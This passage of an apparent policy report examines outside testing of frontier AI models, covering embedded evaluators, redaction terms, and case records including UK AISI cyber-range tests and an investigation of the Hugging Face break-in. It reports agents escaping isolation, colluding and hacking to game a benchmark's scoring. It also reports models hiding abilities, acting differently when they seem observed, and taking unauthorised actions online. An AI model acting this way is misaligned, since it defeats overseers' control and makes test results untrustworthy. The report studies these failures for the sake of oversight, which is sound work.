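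The playbook's examples also support longer testing windows. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After staff reviewed the runs and removed successes that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about six hours. In a UK AISI hacking test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. Reviewing runs and testing with larger budgets both take time, but the playbook sets no minimum window.

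### Why developers set limits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two main reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator with token probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Someone could misuse a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, or leak the method that got past a safety filter. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. According to the taxonomy, leaks are unlikely, and companies can reduce most of these risks with safeguards from other industries.

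Those safeguards take staff time, because someone at the developer has to set up accounts, negotiate terms, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce this work. So would reusing arrangements for the next model, which is easier with a long-term evaluator than with a new one.

Developers can give evaluators grey-box or even white-box access to a model through a special interface while keeping its parameters on their own servers. They can also set evaluators' accounts to expire, limit evaluators to the files they need and record what they open.

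Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including their unpublished test questions. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read, could protect both sides. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The enclave runs a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed results.

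Another tool is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a calculation followed the agreed rules, without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model. These tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. They also suit a fixed benchmark better than an investigation, because an investigator chooses each question after seeing the last answer and might need both sides to approve a new program each time.

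### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but a serious safety test may break the terms of service. Developers commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or ask for dangerous material, and a researcher testing those safeguards has to try both. The company could suspend the researcher's account or even sue. *Safeguarding third party AI research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed the policies of seven major companies and found that many block certain requests or limit functions, which can stop researchers from uncovering safety problems.

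Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. The second promise probably matters more from day to day, since a company can suspend an account in minutes and doing so can end a project. It is difficult to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for applicants.

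Some developers offer more limited protection. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders who independently test a released model may publish their results without OpenAI's approval. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, also allows publication without approval after a model's release. These terms protect a researcher's right to publish, but they don't protect the researcher's account from being closed if the test broke a usage rule.

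### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. On this view, even a long testing period before release comes too late, since a developer may already have used the model internally for months.

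In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. The essay cites the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. It proposes three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Without the first step, nobody outside a company could verify that it was keeping to the other two.

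Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned that week, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

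Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea of embedding outsiders. These statements were social media posts, which don't necessarily bind the companies. Anthropic later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without giving anyone employee-like access.

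The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant other business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
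- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- The company doesn't retaliate with lawsuits, and evaluators can count on their funding after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, except to customers' sensitive data.

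More than 100 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories lead or work for organisations that could be hired as embedded evaluators, such as Transluce and METR. These signatories know from experience what the work requires, but they also stand to gain from it.

OpenAI published its own priorities four days later. Constantin reports that it wanted outsiders to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. The outsiders would check the evidence, whether staff had followed the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also offered grey-box access for testing safeguards, which is deeper than the access it disclosed for GPT-5.

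### What had begun by December

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave it hardware and a place to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with other organisations.

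OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
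|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to employees' | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
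| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they significantly affected the conclusions |

METR's redaction terms in the table are those for its November assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because risks from internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings, including those withheld from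 the public.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, which is the deepest kind of access in the taxonomy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work fits what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation better than it fits an independent check.

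Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, agrees in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans a fuller assessment with Transluce, with broader access, in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

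By early December, Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI towards giving evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had signed up more evaluators, but for narrower and mostly temporary tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation to include embedded evaluators, which would make access depend less on developers' goodwill.

### Capture, redaction and unusable evidence

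Critics objected within days of Amodei's essay. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors given a desk and a badge at a company soon make friends among the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

Amodei's essay cites banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but a bank supervisor represents a regulator and the bank can't simply end the visit, while an evaluator is at Anthropic or OpenAI by invitation. The Forum's demand for several evaluators is a better safeguard against capture, because another group may contradict one that has grown too friendly with the company. Shorter stays would also help, but after six weeks an evaluator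 has barely learned how the company works.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Amodei had promised not to redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, and OpenAI made the same promise to Apollo Research. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

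The right to disclose redactions is a safeguard because it lets readers know that evidence is missing and how much the conclusions depend on it. But readers still can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only as long as METR remains independent.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) raises another objection, that access doesn't automatically produce usable evidence. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Von Arx similarly says that employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

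OpenAI's terms restrict evidence from employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it another way. There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because one employee may be mistaken about another team's work. But an employee with a complaint is unlikely to speak up if OpenAI will be told first. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and Apollo Research may report any refusal to confirm a statement.

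Embedding evaluators in AI companies might even change the behavior they observe. Transluce gave models identical tasks while varying the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator who tests a model from inside the company may need to hide this from the model to see how it responds to other users.

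## Case records: what outsiders tested and what companies did next

Three cases from the second half of 2026 have detailed public records of what outsiders could examine and what they couldn't find out. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. UK AISI tested the hacking ability of three OpenAI models. Three outside researchers investigated how models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

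### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much serious harm without being noticed, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is unlikely. If some of this is wrong, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most catastrophes. The report also lists weak points. For example, models may hide their abilities better and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

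Anthropic engaged METR to check this argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it included no tests of the models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

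METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Each new model is likely to be more capable, so the conclusion will not hold for long. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

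The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers of the public report this but couldn't show them the examples.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed sixteen days later and covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. This time Anthropic shared extensive internal data as well as the private report, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so the sharper criticism in the second can't be attributed simply to better access.

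Earlier reviews suggest that Anthropic revises its documents while METR is reviewing them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it published an original and an updated version of that review. Revising a document may lead to a safer model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safer.

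### UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

To test OpenAI's models, UK AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, which each contained a weak point for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in.

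Between 10 and 13 November, before the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute tested a version of the model without its cyber safeguards. Only OpenAI could have supplied that version. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
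| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended practice network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all the runs used the same network, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

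UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with the safeguards applied in public use. The test network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore can't show whether a customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company whose security staff were watching.

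At the median costs, the 23 successful runs used roughly $6,700 worth of tokens. Building the range took five months. One engineer's pay for that time would be about $87,000 at the $4,000 a week assumed earlier, and the work probably took several people. The models beat the range the first time the institute used it. The institute can still use it to see whether cheaper models catch up, but it can now compare the best models only by how long they take and how much their tokens cost, not by whether they succeed.

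The institute also needed the developer to provide enough capacity. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take almost eight days if done one after another, twice as long as the testing window, so the institute must have run several at once. A strict limit on simultaneous runs would have prevented this.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the institute published its results on 1 December. By launch, OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" in its own scheme for cyber risk. The institute said its results supported that rating, and they gave OpenAI no obvious reason to change course. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

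### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way, which means that many agents could pass only by cheating.

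Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. The investigators took no payment and agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

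OpenAI first invited the team for two days. During its first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The team pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in total. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The extra visits substantially changed the report, which would have been much weaker if the team had only had the two days first planned.

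The 1,300 transcripts were too long for a team of three to read. Many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts created a problem, because the model also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that its analysis often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. They didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which made its mistakes hard to find by hand.

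The Decoder lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. The team had only part of it.

| What METR wants for a thorough investigation | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or copies of the test environment | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
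| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |

OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would repeat the behavior or do something worse in other circumstances.

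The agreement also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Almost all the evidence dates from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has described agents sending one another unauthorised messages during training since May, and breaking further into its systems after 13 July. The outsiders could therefore explain that week's events but not whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

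OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't public. The team's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Their admission is evidence that dependence on a company can influence careful investigators even when nobody tells them what to write.

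The outside report appeared on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI published its own technical report, which drew partly on the outside team's work, but the team had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

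### How much work it took, and who had to agree

The Hugging Face investigation took 18 person-days on OpenAI's premises, plus any time the team spent writing elsewhere. Its computing bill was about ten times the cost of running the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard once, or roughly $22,000 per person-day on site. UK AISI's largest expense was probably the months of work on the range. METR's October review took less work because the reviewers only had to read and assess a document, and its conclusions are tentative as a result.

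All of this work required the company's agreement. Anthropic could have blocked the October review after reading it. OpenAI decided whether UK AISI got an unreleased model without safeguards, and the dates it chose determined which part of the July incident the investigators could examine. The companies were fairly cooperative in each case, and OpenAI gave METR more time and data than it had first offered. A company with more to hide could have stopped cooperating after two days or refused from the beginning.

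The list of evaluation reports on METR's website shows the same dependence over a longer period. It has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships, all of them on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. These are open-weight models, so METR can run them without permission.

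Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic had an AI system search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, and found three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and this set contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

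This happened before METR had found anything, so a count of evaluators' findings would not include the benefit. The incidents also showed a danger of outside testing. All four took place in test environments from the same evaluation partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

Three well-documented cases say little about how companies usually react to bad news. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026, covers far more. Stephen Casper and three co-researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, or about 11 a month. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers sorted them with these rules:

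- **Adverse finding.** The finding rests on empirical evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and it may point to a credible safety hazard as developers' own published safety frameworks define one. There were 211 of these, or 19% of all findings.
- **Significant risk.** The finding also meets criteria that the researchers set in advance. This left 179.
- **Documented company response.** The company has publicly described a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and has explicitly attributed it to the finding.

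Of the 179 significant findings, 154, or 86%, had no such response on record. The other 25 did.

The researchers also looked for effects on policy and found documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings. Only one of those 40 cases involved binding action.

Defining hazards by the developers' own frameworks was a good decision, because a company can't easily dismiss a finding about a danger it has promised to manage. The method still requires some judgement, since two people may disagree about whether a new safeguard is proportionate to a risk. Companies also had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out.

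The Belfer Center researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. They don't conclude that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings, though readers could easily misread the figure that way.

### Whether silence means inaction

The share of findings with a documented response depends on two unknown rates:

documented share = share of findings acted on × share of those actions that the company documents and attributes

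The study found documented, attributed responses to 14% of significant findings. That is the share companies acted on if they documented and attributed everything they did. If they documented half of their actions, they acted on 28%, and if they documented a fifth, they acted on 70%. Public documents alone can't show which figure is closest to the truth. For companies to have acted on half of the 179 findings, they would need to have dealt with 65 of the 154 that have no response on record.

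A company can have several ordinary reasons to fix a problem without announcing it. An announcement might help attackers who still use an older version. It might attract a lawsuit or look like an admission that the company's own testing had failed. Sometimes the company already knew about the problem, so crediting an outsider would be wrong.

The selection of findings may also make companies look less responsive than they are. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication. If an evaluator then leaves a repaired flaw out of its report, the study's data will omit a successful response. Other findings leave the company with little it can repair, because many academic papers test models that the developer has already replaced, and no company can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

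The three cases show how strict the standard is, although two of them came too late for the study. OpenAI's withdrawal of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is a serious mitigation, but it apparently happened before METR's team arrived, so it can't be credited to the team. GPT-6.2 Astra already had its "Critical" rating when UK AISI published. If Anthropic improves its next risk report because of METR's criticism, that probably won't count as a mitigation, because a report is neither a safeguard nor a change to a model.

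Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) probably comes closer to meeting the standard. It describes changes the company made in August, after three incidents of its own and a separate one reported by UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. But Anthropic presents the changes as a response to all the incidents together, so a strict reader might decide that no single change was a response to UK AISI's finding specifically.

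These objections weaken the case that silent companies did nothing, but they don't make the companies' record good. Customers and governments can't rely on fixes they don't know about. A company that acts on a warning could usually say so in a sentence without revealing the details, and the frameworks that define these hazards are also public promises to manage them. If companies had quietly fixed most of the problems, they would also have a strong commercial reason to say so.

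The easiest way to get better evidence than company announcements is to repeat the original test. An evaluator who has found a way around a model's safeguards can try it again a month later with ordinary customer access. If it still works, the company hasn't fixed that flaw, even if it has announced a fix.

If the method no longer works, the company may have fixed the flaw deliberately, or a routine update may have removed it by accident. An evaluator who has found several similar flaws could tell which happened by reporting them to the company one at a time, in random order, a few weeks apart. If each flaw disappears soon after it is reported, while the unreported ones can still be exploited, the reports are probably the cause. This would be irresponsible for the most dangerous flaws, which the company should hear about at once.

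Retests work much better for safeguards than for findings about a company's monitoring or internal use of AI. To follow up on those findings, someone has to look at the company's internal records, such as its list of known problems, the dates of changes and the reasons staff gave for them. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this.

A standard written reply would also help. The evaluator could send the company each serious finding with a deadline and ask whether it will fix the problem, has already fixed it, or disagrees. Publishing the reply, or the fact that none came, would let readers tell a considered refusal from neglect. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those used in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The 154 blanks in the record would be much more informative under such a system.

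### Who should have to prove what

Some critics who fear that AI could cause human extinction think evaluations of this sort do more harm than good. They argue that evaluation wrongly puts the burden of proof on outsiders, because a developer may keep building more powerful models until an outsider shows that a particular one is dangerous. They think the developer should have to prove that a research programme won't kill everyone when experts seriously disagree about whether it could.

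The critics add that evaluators can't supply the missing proof of safety. UK AISI, for example, has said it does not aim to designate any system as safe. Yet the public may be reassured by a test that found nothing alarming. The critics also doubt the evaluators' plan for making a difference, which assumes laws will require outside audits and force companies to act on bad results. They say no such laws exist and that evaluation draws money and talented people away from campaigns to pass them. Some also object to evaluators' financial and personal ties to developers.

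Defenders of evaluation reply that legislation has begun, with the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that evaluators' work helped bring it about. They add that in common-law countries an activity is generally legal until lawmakers restrict it, so anyone who wants restrictions has to persuade lawmakers first, and measured results help with that. A law that made developers prove safety would also need tests and trained organisations to judge the proof. Drug regulation in the United States developed in stages, and companies have had to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, only since 1962.

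Only one of the Belfer Center's 211 cases was binding, which supports the critics' view that a bad result has little force today. It doesn't support their claim that evaluation displaces regulation, which would require evidence about what the same people and money would otherwise have achieved. The 40 cases of policy uptake count somewhat against that claim.

The complaint about the burden of proof also applies better to some evaluations than to others. UK AISI had to build a network and show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into it. In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, Anthropic has to make the case for safety and METR only has to find the weak steps. In May, METR found one such case inadequate without having to show that any model was dangerous. But METR can't stop Anthropic from using a model, even when Anthropic fails to prove its case.

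These reviews can also give false comfort. A company could truthfully quote METR's October judgement that the risk was low and leave out that METR attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities. A law that required proof of safety before release would give such omissions legal consequences. Outsiders would still have to check the proof, and they would need more evidence than the company's own report.

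## Who pays the evaluator: theory, a field experiment and proposed schemes

Outsiders who check a company's safety claims have to be paid, and whoever pays them may influence what they report. Economists have studied this problem in finance and pollution control, where the inspected company usually hires its own inspector. The evidence from AI testing is better for some steps of their argument than for others.

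### Why too few tests get paid for

A published test result is what economists call a public good. Any number of people can use it, and the tester can't easily charge them. Suppose a careful test of a model costs $24,000, roughly the OSWorld-Pro budget for GPT-5.6 Sol, and would save 1,000 businesses $500 each by helping them avoid a bad choice. The test is worth $500,000 in total, but no business will pay $24,000 to save $500. The tester could sell the results privately, but then most of the people who could benefit would never see them.

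If this is right, tests will be scarce except where somebody has a private reason to pay for them. Developers have such a reason because good scores help sell models. Curi reports that some current evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, told her that many tests measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

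The counts of public results only partly fit this prediction. Outsiders rarely repeat a developer's own test, and obscure models get little attention. But outside results on popular models are plentiful, probably because they bring visitors to leaderboards and citations to academics. The shortage should be worst for expensive tests that bring little prestige.

### Choosing a lenient tester

A developer that pays for a test can compare testers before hiring one, so a tester with a reputation for harsh reports may lose work to a milder one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Securities backed by risky mortgages had top ratings until the housing market collapsed, even though the government had officially designated the agencies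 that rated them.

Price competition has the same effect, since careless testers have lower costs. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that a credible audit market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The writer has a commercial interest in such a market, but the point about costs is sound.

A developer can gain from choosing among testers even if all of them are honest. Suppose testers use different tools and tasks, so their scores for the same model vary with a standard deviation of five points. A developer that commissions three tests and publishes only the most favourable score will, on average, report a score about four points better than the typical one.

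Direct evidence of such shopping by AI developers is scarce, partly because tests that a developer commissions and then withholds leave no public record. The best-documented case of choosing among results comes from a public leaderboard.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

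Arena turns visitors' votes into ratings with a formula from the same family as chess ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A lead of 11 points means voters prefer the model 51.6% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. Because the votes are a sample, each rating includes some luck. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and picks the highest-rated, that rating will on average be about two standard errors too high.

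How much this matters is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that this result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. Arena puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in. Arena's figure implies a standard error of about five points, so picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about ten points.

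Arena is probably right about luck. For a developer to gain 100 points by picking the best of 20 variants, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 54 points, far more than chance would produce with thousands of votes. Ratings could vary more widely if the variants differ in quality, but then the winner really is the one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers are adapting models to Arena's voters instead of making them better in general. New votes remove the luck from a score but not the effect of this tailoring.

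The developers also get data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that this is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

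Arena denies favouring anyone. It says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that every developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that large companies submit more because they build more. The same rule for everyone can still give the most help to developers with 27 variants to submit. Arena promised that if more than ten variants were in testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, criticised an earlier reply from Arena for ignoring the withheld scores, from which the public could learn how well a developer's other attempts had done. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

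The critics also have a stake, since several of them work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. But their main finding doesn't depend on trusting them, because Arena agrees that developers test variants in private and that it publishes scores only for released models. This is good evidence that developers choose among results when they can, but it doesn't show that they pay for leniency, because the dispute is about disclosure rather than money.

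### Needing access next time

An evaluator who takes no money may still need the developer's permission to test its next model. Criticising the developer fully is then in the evaluator's own interest only if

benefit of publishing > chance of losing access × value of future access

Evaluators have a stronger temptation to soften a report when the access they could lose is more valuable. An embedded evaluator has more to lose than one who tests released models through an ordinary account, and someone testing a downloaded open-weight model has almost nothing to lose.

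The best evidence for this is that the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face incident admitted that worry about future invitations influenced their report. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of Arena's problems grew out of gradual concessions to large developers, which would make sense because the site needs the leading models to attract visitors. Nobody has measured the size of the effect. One could compare the same evaluator's reports on models tested with and without the developer's cooperation, but METR's list has only three evaluations without it, too few for a fair comparison.

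The risk of losing readers' trust discourages evaluators from being too lenient. But this only works if readers can find out that a report was too lenient, which usually requires a second test.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

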